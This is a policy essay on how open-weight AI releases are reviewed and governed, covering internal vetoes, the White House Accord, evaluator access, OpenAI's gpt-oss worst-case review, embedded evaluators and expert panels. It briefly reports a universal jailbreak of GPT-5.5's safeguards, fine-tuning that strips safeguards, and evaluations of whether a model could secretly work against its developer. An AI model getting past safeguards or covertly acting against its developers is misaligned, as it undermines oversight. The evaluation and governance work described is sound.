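Thinking Machines Lab admits that it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving to the next stage of the procedure, how to treat uncertainty, what would make it pause, or how to measure whether society is ready. Until it does, the same managers decide at each stage whether the evidence is good enough, and an outsider cannot show that they violated the procedure.

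Thinking Machines' first models did not go through all the stages in public. On the day it launched Inkling in July 2026, the company offered both downloadable weights and hosted fine-tuning, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It held back the weights of a lighter version, Inkling-Small, and released them after it finished testing.

Thinking Machines Lab justified both releases by comparing the models with what was already available. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned versions of each model to comply with harmful requests, and even these gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did. This test is reasonable for a model that trails the leaders, but it has a weakness as a general rule, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Successive developers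 could each pass the test with a slightly more dangerous model, until one of them released a model that none would have released in a single step. The company says that matching existing models is not sufficient, but it has not yet set a limit.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it again, and appoint an independent board committee to receive all the reports.

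The committee must "ensure any issues identified are remediated", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That could justify stopping a release, but the four commitments do not expressly let the committee do so and do not treat open weights separately. OpenAI's committee already has clearer authority under its agreements with the two states. The auditors' task is similarly limited, because they assess whether a company's controls are working, not whether a model would be safe once those controls were gone.

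The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and may influence how.

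Officials and the companies added dates on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but nobody can fine it. The Accord also leaves out much of the open-weight field. Amazon, Thinking Machines Lab and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, did not sign it.

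### What makes an internal veto credible

Reviewers who can lose their jobs for blocking a release have a reason to approve it. Fixed terms and protection from dismissal would reduce that pressure, as they do for judges. The California memorandum names Kolter as the committee's first chair but does not guarantee him a term. Employees such as a Responsible Scaling Officer are under more pressure, because their pay and promotion usually depend on the executives they may have to oppose.

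A reviewer also needs evidence that does not come through those executives. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the non-profit a grantmaking organisation. If other directors share that view, the committee may defer to the people it is supposed to check. For an open release, it would need its own experts to test what an attacker could do with the weights, because a company that normally sells hosted access may not have done so.

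If a body published its reasons, outsiders could judge whether it applies its rules consistently. OpenAI's two formal delays became public through a lawsuit, and without the reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the committee would treat a similar model the same way next year. OpenAI must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which would be a natural place to explain such decisions. OpenAI could leave out technical details that would help an attacker and still describe the kind of danger it found and what would change the decision.

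Outside enforcement matters most when the company and its reviewers disagree. OpenAI's conditions are unusually strong on this point because the San Francisco Superior Court can resolve disputes under the California memorandum. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor the company every quarter and sue if necessary. A court could plausibly act if OpenAI took away the committee's veto or ignored it. It would be much harder to prove that the committee had used poor judgment, particularly if it did not publish its reasons.

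Timing is an even bigger problem for open weights, because California's attorney general could learn that OpenAI had published a model's weights only when everyone else did. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a move of its headquarters out of California, but the rule does not cover model releases.

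## What can outside reviewers find out before weights are published?

Outside reviewers can affect a model's release only if they assess it before the weights are published, while the developer still controls what they see. The developer also knows things about the model that reviewers cannot check, a problem known as information asymmetry. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as tests that confirm a developer's safety claims or add evidence to them. Reviewers can do this only for the claims that the developer lets them examine.

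### What the developer knows and a reviewer does not

Outside reviewers often don't know what data a developer trained its model on. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, an assessment of what the company discloses, found that OpenAI had not clearly stated how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. Reviewers who haven't seen the training data can only guess whether it contained the answers to a test, in which case a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. They also have to guess whether the developer removed dangerous biology texts before training, which may leave the model without knowledge it would otherwise have.

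The developer also knows the results of its unpublished tests, the score that would have made it stop, and which safeguards failed during development. UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5, a hosted OpenAI model, and after six hours of expert work found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting past them. OpenAI said it had fixed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public has only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. Even a highly skilled reviewer may examine a different version from the one the developer releases.

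Open weights make it easier to check that the published model is the one reviewers tested. A reviewer can record a digital fingerprint of the tested files, a short code that changes if any number in the files changes. Anyone can later compare it with the fingerprint of the published files. A repository such as Hugging Face could refuse files that do not match.

### What each level of access can establish

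*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies reviews by what the reviewer can access. At the time, outside reviewers of the leading closed models mostly had black-box access, so they could only send queries and read the answers. White-box access adds the weights and the ability to change them. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. The table adapts this scheme and gives fine-tuning its own row, because a developer can offer it without handing over the weights.

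| Access | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That the model does something dangerous in the cases the reviewer tried | That it is safe in other cases, or after someone modifies it |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Whether further training brings out abilities that the model did not show before | Why the model behaves as it does, or what changes the service doesn't allow would do |
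| Full weights | How safeguards fail, and how dangerous a modified copy becomes in the reviewer's hands | How the developer trained the model and what its own tests found |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions | Whether the documents are accurate, unless the reviewer can also test the model |

Querying a model gives only weak evidence that it is safe, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Hosted models often have separate filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and Casper and colleagues point out that a reviewer limited to queries cannot study the filters and the model separately. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, so a favorable review of the hosted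 model may not apply after release.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least the ability to query the system. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, work regardless of its internal design, and carry fewer risks for the developer than deeper access. To reduce the security risk of deeper access, Casper and colleagues suggest letting reviewers run any analysis on the weights without being able to copy them.

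A developer has less reason to guard the weights from a reviewer if it plans to publish them in a month. Security still matters because the reviewer may conclude that the model is too dangerous to release, and a stolen copy would then cause the harm that the review could have prevented.

Reading a developer's documents can be enough to expose poor reasoning that testing the model would not reveal. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and framing, among other flaws.

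Reviewers have gained deeper access since 2024. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But METR was studying whether AI agents used inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. Reviewers need different tests to assess the risk from an attacker with a copy of the weights.

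### Why open weights raise the bar

Reviewers of an open model must judge what other people could turn it into, whereas a hosted model can be judged more or less as customers will use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewers should measure the most dangerous ability that a well-resourced group could extract from the weights. Tests that use only queries give a lower bound on that danger. The framework therefore recommends full access to the weights and internal states, and treats worst-case testing of modified versions as necessary before an open release. The recommendation has some credibility because Zhipu (also called Z.AI), which publishes its own models, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.

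Tse and colleagues divide potential users into four groups, from ordinary people to organisations with resources similar to the developer's. An open release gives all four access at once. Ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can remove them and publish the modified model. So a reviewer cannot dismiss a modification just because few people could make it.

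Reviewers still have to assume how capable an attacker would be, and this assumption can determine their verdict. Zhang found that evaluations often leave it unstated. He proposes that, before they begin, evaluators describe the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly publish their analysis plan before a trial so that they cannot choose a convenient one after seeing the data.

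All this takes more resources than sending queries. The reviewer needs enough computing power to modify a large model, and specialists who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds expert. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience to set a human baseline for a single biology test. Few non-profits can assemble such a group at short notice for every model.

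Even with generous access, reviewers could not guarantee that a model is safe. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as Zhang reports. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the specific settings of a test. Reviewers can therefore give stronger grounds for stopping a release than for allowing one.

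### How outsiders reviewed gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 is a well-documented example of outside review before an open release. The company ran its worst-case tests on modified versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker OpenAI had in mind as someone with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

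OpenAI then compared the modified versions with experts and with o3, a stronger hosted model that it had rated below its "high" level of danger.

| Test | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge | 63%, a strong score for a PhD expert, and 80%, the experts' consensus | All models tested passed 63%, none passed 80% |
| Correcting published laboratory procedures | 42%, the median expert | All models scored lower |
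| Correcting unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4%, a strong score among 12 PhD experts | All models scored lower |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | The score of o3 | Modified gpt-oss was 3 percentage points lower |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Completing an attack without help | No model succeeded |

The Safety Advisory Group concluded from these tests that even the modified model was below the "high" level in both fields. The results depended slightly on which version OpenAI tested. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version, and their modified model beat o3 by one point on practical biology knowledge. In the model card, which covers the release version, o3 scored higher. A gap this small may be due to chance, but it could change the conclusion if a model scored near a threshold.

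OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models in general more dangerous. It hired SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, to test the modified model. On average, the model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528, which SecureBio treated as the most capable open model at the time. Two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while the work was under way. OpenAI ran its own comparison and found them competitive with the modified gpt-oss. Its claim that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the dangerous abilities of open models therefore rested partly on tests that SecureBio had not run.

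Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated the rival models, and so overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because they did not modify the rivals in the same way. They say they may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because their training material was small and incomplete and they gave the model fairly simple tools. They warn that small increases can add up over successive releases.

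Three outside parties reviewed OpenAI's method: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the experiments and a one-hour session with the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent. For example, it added a laboratory skills test whose answers were not available online and replaced an outdated virology test. It rejected a proposal to drop one of the biology tests from its criteria, arguing that this would leave a major gap.

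METR (2025) describes the limits more fully. METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted 9 of these as adopted, but the totals in METR's own table come to 8. OpenAI had ruled out any suggestion that would take more than 14 business days to carry out. The first test transcripts it gave METR came from o4-mini, a hosted model on which it had tried the method, rather than from gpt-oss. The choice of assumed attacker also limited the review's scope, which excluded any new danger that would arise if a biology start-up retrained gpt-oss extensively for its own research and published the result.

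METR was most concerned about the threshold for calling a model highly dangerous. It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. METR could therefore judge how well OpenAI had measured the model, but not whether the thresholds were right or whether OpenAI had kept to them.

OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's account before publication. It asked METR to remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one, because it considered the draft confidential. METR complied and said its conclusions had not changed.

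The reviewers improved the evidence, but OpenAI was free to decide how to use it. Its chief executive, or someone he designated, had the final say on the release. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, because that was outside its task.

### What outsiders learn after release

CAISI and UK AISI need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the two bodies as voluntary. Once the weights are public, either body can download the model, choose its own tests and publish the results without asking the developer. Both evaluated Zhipu's GLM-5.2 without relying on Zhipu's own assessment, and found that its cyber skills trailed those of the best closed models.

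Publishing the weights removes only part of the developer's advantage over outside reviewers, because the weights don't come with the training data or the records of failed tests. An evaluation done after publication also comes too late to stop that release, however good it is. It is more useful for the next release decision, because defenders can learn from it what to prepare for and later reviewers can use it as a tested baseline.

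Zhipu tried to learn some of this earlier when it released GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested the model under controlled conditions before hosted access began, and that Zhipu published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Their account does not name the partners or describe what they found. In October, Epoch AI reported the model's attacks on Firefox. The partners may have missed this ability, or they may have found it and Zhipu may have judged it acceptable. Outsiders could have known which if the partners' findings had been published.

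Even before release, government intelligence agencies may know more than developers about which groups want to build a weapon and which step they can't complete. Without that knowledge, a developer could test its model for the wrong ability. But agencies are reluctant to share this information. Under a US executive order of June 2026, the government will assess models' cyber abilities against a classified benchmark and give developers the results only "as appropriate", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer that learns only that its model failed can't easily fix the problem or contest the result.

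### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, see tests that failed and ask the staff about them. This would address most of the gaps described above.

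The two companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Both worried that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals. Such terms are hard to agree because a fact, such as how a company trained its model, can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk.

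Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks at the company and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk staff. They cannot normally see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say so publicly if it considers a redaction excessive.

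These are much better terms than METR had for gpt-oss. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic invited METR and could ask it to leave, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, Faculty, was more questionable. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the company they assess. Accenture would have a conflict of interest much like Anthropic's, since it could lose business over a harsh report.

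On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each team the access it needs for a particular assessment, which is narrower than an employee's access.

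A bigger limitation for decisions about open weights is what these assessments examine. OpenAI's first round concerns models during training and internal use. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developer and whether OpenAI would notice. The findings would help little in judging what a stranger could do with a downloaded copy. Anthropic offers its Claude models only as a hosted service, and neither company's arrangements cover Moonshot AI, DeepSeek or Zhipu. To inform a decision about releasing weights, an embedded team would need to test modified versions of the model and finish before the publication date.

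### Disclosure duties and whistleblowers

A law can require developers to disclose information they would rather keep private. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to share how they govern and reduce risks, and the EU's AI Act requires documentation and transparency, as Zhang notes. Such general descriptions would not have answered METR's question about OpenAI's threshold. A more useful rule would require a developer to give reviewers its thresholds before testing begins. METR suggests sharing them at that stage as a practical compromise if the developer cannot keep the same published thresholds for every model.

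Reviewers should also disclose what access they had. Readers cannot interpret the result properly without that information, as Casper and colleagues argue. A finding of no serious danger is stronger evidence after a month with the full weights than after a week of queries.

The timing of disclosure matters more for open weights than for hosted models. Meta's full report on Muse Spark Open, for example, was due too late for outsiders to use it to argue for a delay. A company can also disclose only what it has examined. Meta never tested what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the original Muse Spark, so requiring it to publish its test results would not have answered that question. A reviewer who could demand missing tests would have been more useful.

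Employees may be the only people who know that a test is missing or that managers ignored a bad result. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, the dismissals could discourage others from speaking, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to do so.

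Whistleblower protection would need to cover conversations with approved outside reviewers as well as reports to a government. It should not cover passing on the weights themselves, since an employee who did that could end up making the release decision for everyone. A company could still dismiss someone for leaking trade secrets unrelated to safety, but evidence of danger often contains trade secrets, so courts would have to settle hard cases.

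Embedded evaluators give employees a safer way to share information, if the evaluators can use what they hear. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. According to the terms Zvi quotes, if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An employee's warning could therefore influence Apollo's investigation without becoming public.

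## How would an independent expert panel decide?

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can report what they find, but the companies still decide what to release. An independent panel of specialists with no stake in the model would study the evidence and take over some or all of that decision. Researchers and think tanks have proposed several versions since 2022. The proposals differ on who would sit on the panel, who would pay for it and whether the developer would have to follow its decision or could treat it as advice.

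### A board that advises

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, proposed a review board for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. They thought developers should not set their release policies alone, because one careless release could harm everyone and companies in a hurry tend to invest too little in responsible development.

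Under one plan, a developer announces which models outside researchers may apply to study. A researcher submits a two- or three-page proposal explaining the work's purpose, the access it requires and how to limit any harm. The chairs of a review board assign the proposal to at least three reviewers, including the developer, and then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer it. The developer makes the final decision, but the wider research community will know if it departs from the advice.

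The plan covers access for researchers but not public release. Liang and colleagues hoped that norms would grow out of many small decisions, each about a particular researcher, model and purpose, much as judges build case law. A panel deciding on open weights would lose this advantage because it would have to judge every possible user and purpose at once. It also could not respond to a bad decision by withdrawing access.

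### A supervisor that can stop a release

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that someone outside the company should be able to stop a release. It compares Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators with bank supervision and finds that the plan lacks three features. A bank does not pay its supervisor, the supervisor can escalate a concern by known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor can ultimately act, for example by freezing a product.

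The plan starts with a decision register, which a developer could adopt alone. Before each important decision, the developer would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The challenger's pay and promotion could not depend on the decision going through. The public would see only a summary. An outside supervisor would keep the evidence and the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object safely.

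The supervisor would work inside the company under a contract that let it halt certain actions, including releasing a model above a stated level of capability. A separate body would publicly judge whether each company had shown who could stop its decisions. The table compares these two bodies with the board that Liang and colleagues proposed.

| | Review board (Liang and colleagues) | Supervisor (Rosenbacke and colleagues) | Public body (Rosenbacke and colleagues) |
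|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A researcher asks for access | A planned release above a stated capability, among other actions | A company explains who can stop its decisions |
| Members | People from universities, industry and civil society, including the developer | An independent team in each company | Five to seven people, none from a company or fund under judgment |
| Appointment | Open; chairs assign reviewers | Company cannot dismiss the person who holds the stop | Three-year terms; only a majority of the other members can remove someone |
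| Funding | Open | A pool that all participating companies pay into | A levy on companies and investors, at most 20% from any one |
| Access | The researcher's proposal | The same as an employee's | Written answers only, no weights |
| Voting rule | None; chairs summarise the reviews | One person holds the stop | Open |
| Deadline | None | A time limit at each step, length open | Eight weeks for its first judgments |
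| Appeal | None, but the researcher can revise the proposal | A fast appeal, details open | None, but the company's reply appears beside the judgment |
| Reasons | Public by default | Public summaries; overrides published with a name and a reason | Always public |
| Binding? | No | Yes, on companies that sign | No |

The public body has the most detailed rules, but it cannot stop a release or examine a model. The supervisor could stop a release, but Rosenbacke and colleagues leave the hardest questions about that power to a later stage, such as how much evidence a stop would require and how long it would last. They also acknowledge that a contract would be weakest in the most important cases, since a company facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere, so they expect a lasting system to need legislation. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this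 kind of decision review.

The original developer of an open model holds the weights until it uploads them, and until then a supervisor could work there as easily as at a company that sells hosted access. Rosenbacke and colleagues see a gap for open models because there is no company for a supervisor to sit inside once the weights are public, which is true of the modified copies that strangers make.

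### What standard the panel would apply

A panel also needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* says the US government began vetting closed models in 2026 without a settled one. Nobody knew what a company had to do to pass, so the piece predicted that every request would be refused until a standard existed. An expert panel could also refuse by default, since its members would be blamed far more for a disaster than for a useful model that was never released.

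*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that some future models should not be released openly, "at least not initially", because they would be too dangerous, and that a rigorous risk assessment should inform each decision. It recommends that developers, standards bodies and open-source communities work out together which parts of a model to release and when, and that governments step in if the stakes are high enough. A panel could use these principles to organise its questions, but it would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

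*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers of access, in which a model becomes more open as the evidence of its safety improves. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, as with the medical records in UK Biobank. Others might use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them access to the weights. Some models might eventually be too dangerous for any tier. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests, with specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

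Tiers would let a panel give a more useful answer than yes or no. But the tier for vetted downloads is hard to enforce, because each researcher receives a complete copy of the weights and could leak it. In February 2023 Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and the weights were circulating publicly about a week later. A panel that considers a public release unacceptable should prefer the sandbox, unless it trusts every recipient to keep the files secure.

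### An obligation to release

The panels described so far could do little about example B, in which a developer withholds a useful model because hosted access earns more. In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a remedy in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. American AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Under the proposal, a company that claimed this protection would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

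The companies have a reason to accept. As Just Security explains, the law is unclear enough that company lawyers hesitate to let researchers contact counterparts at rival firms about security problems. The companies particularly want to work together against distillation by Chinese developers. In return, the public would get American open models that it could rely on when planning. Gupta and colleagues note that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. They also expect regular releases to lower prices, because many hosting companies would compete to run the same model.

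Under this arrangement, a company must publish a model that passes the evaluation but may keep selling one that fails as a hosted service. A company that earns more from hosted access would therefore benefit if its model failed. It could exaggerate the danger or do little to fix a flaw, so the evaluator would have to check claims of danger as carefully as claims of safety. The company might also meet its obligation by publishing a model too weak to threaten its own sales.

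Gupta and colleagues accept that a suitable model must be strong enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to release, and must not threaten the company's intellectual property. They argue that a narrow range of models meets these conditions. Companies that do not want the antitrust protection, probably including most Chinese developers, would have no reason to accept the bargain.

### The bird flu papers

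The closest precedent for an expert panel on open weights is the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. It advises the federal government on biological research that could also help someone cause harm. The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members, and federal agencies send nonvoting representatives.

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. Fouchier submitted his results to the journal *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both projects, asked the board whether publication would make misuse easier and what to do about it.

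The board unanimously advised that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government passed this advice along in December 2011 and began working on a way to give the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The journals held the papers in the meantime. In January, leading flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

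In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 experts, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's.

Several things had changed. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air did not die, and the board concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse. It had also heard that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Officials had failed to find a practical way to share the details with only selected people, and the government had just issued a new policy for overseeing such research.

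Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. Even if he was wrong, the board had no laboratory of its own and depended on the evidence others gave it, a weakness that careful voting rules would not fix.

The decision to publish rested with the journals, which had followed the board's advice voluntarily. The US government could have classified the research but did not. Only the Dutch government insisted on permission, requiring Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent the revised paper abroad. It granted the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, nine to ten months after the scientists submitted them.

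The bird flu board chose to have the details shared selectively, but no system existed for doing so. When that proved unworkable, the only choices left were to publish in full or not at all. A panel on weights should therefore recommend restricted access only if a secure service already exists to provide it. The board also had more time than a panel on weights could expect, because nobody else was likely to publish the same experiment within weeks, whereas open models catch up with closed ones in a few months.

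### One model, day by day

Suppose a panel of seven must approve the open release of any model above a set level of capability. It has 45 days to decide and needs four votes to approve or refuse. The model, the panel and the results in this table are invented.

| Day | What happens | What causes delay or doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits the weights, its test results and the thresholds it set in advance | The chair must check that nothing is missing before the clock starts |
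| 3 | Two members step aside, one because she advises a company that sells hosted access, the other because the developer donates computing to his laboratory | The panel has no substitutes |
| 7 | The panel's evaluators start running the model on secure machines | They needed a week to agree terms and find the computing power |
| 10 | Evaluators begin training the model to attack software | Few outside the companies have done this before |
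| 20 | A developer abroad publishes a similar open model | The evaluators must test this one too |
| 30 | The modified model breaks into four of ten test systems, and the foreign model into three | The difference could be chance |
| 35 | The developer offers to remove some hacking skills | An altered model needs new tests |
| 42 | Three members vote to approve and two to refuse | Neither side has four votes |
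| 45 | The deadline passes | The panel has not decided |

Recusals can cause deadlock if a decision always requires four votes. Four votes are 57% of a seven-member panel, but if two members recuse themselves, four votes are 80% of the remaining five, so any two can block a decision. The panel could avoid this by appointing substitutes in advance or by requiring a majority of the members who sit. It would also need to give the chair a casting vote in case an even number remained.

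Someone must also decide beforehand what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If the developer may then publish, the two members who voted to refuse have lost, even though the panel never approved the model. If the developer must wait, those two hold a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposed framework for US government testing that uses the more permissive rule. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and developers could go ahead if the agency ran out of time. If CAISI were understaffed, models could therefore be released before their evaluations were finished.

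Combining the two rules makes sense for open weights. If the panel had not decided by the first deadline, the developer would have to wait, because a release can't be undone. The extension would be short and would end in permission unless a majority of the panel gave written reasons for refusing. This would give the panel time to test the altered model offered on day 35, but the panel couldn't block its release by doing nothing.

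Rosenbacke and colleagues propose another safeguard against slow reviews. Before starting, the panel would define what it needed to check. Afterward, it would publish how long the review took alongside how long the developer took to build the model. If reviews kept falling behind, the public could see that the panel needed more staff or a narrower task. They acknowledge that a review can finish on time and still be wrong.

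Even a panel that decided on time would use up much of the period in which refusing a release could make a difference. If the developer appealed and the appeal took another 30 days, the whole process would last 75 days. By then, another developer might be close to publishing an equally capable open model.

### Who would be fit to serve

Some critics doubt that a panel could stay independent. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others warn that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. Companies that sell hosted access would gain from a strict panel, and developers of open models would gain from a lenient one.

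Designers disagree about how to prevent this. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give no seat on their public body to any company it judges, and would make members of the supervisor's team wait before they could work for one. Liang and colleagues would let developers take part because a board without them might lose touch with reality, though they accept that the public would not trust a board dominated by developers. A panel could get most of the benefits of both approaches by questioning the developer's staff as witnesses and then voting without them.

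Funding is harder to keep independent of the companies. The public body's limit of 20% per contributor prevents any one company from controlling the budget, but five companies with the same interest could still provide all of it. Investors would pay part of the levy, but many own shares in the same companies. A tax, or a legally required fee for every large developer, would be safer because the companies could not threaten to stop paying.

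Finding members may be the hardest problem. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Many of those who stay at universities rely on companies for computing power, like the member who stepped aside on day 3.

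Özcan and colleagues would draw more on people from neighbouring fields. They point to the scientific advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which regularly assesses whether advances in chemistry affect the chemical weapons treaty. A biosecurity expert who may know little about training a model can still judge whether its advice would help an attacker, while technical staff at a government institute do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology says there are only about five frontier developers, so a single government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That count leaves out many developers of open models, whose releases would add to the team's work.

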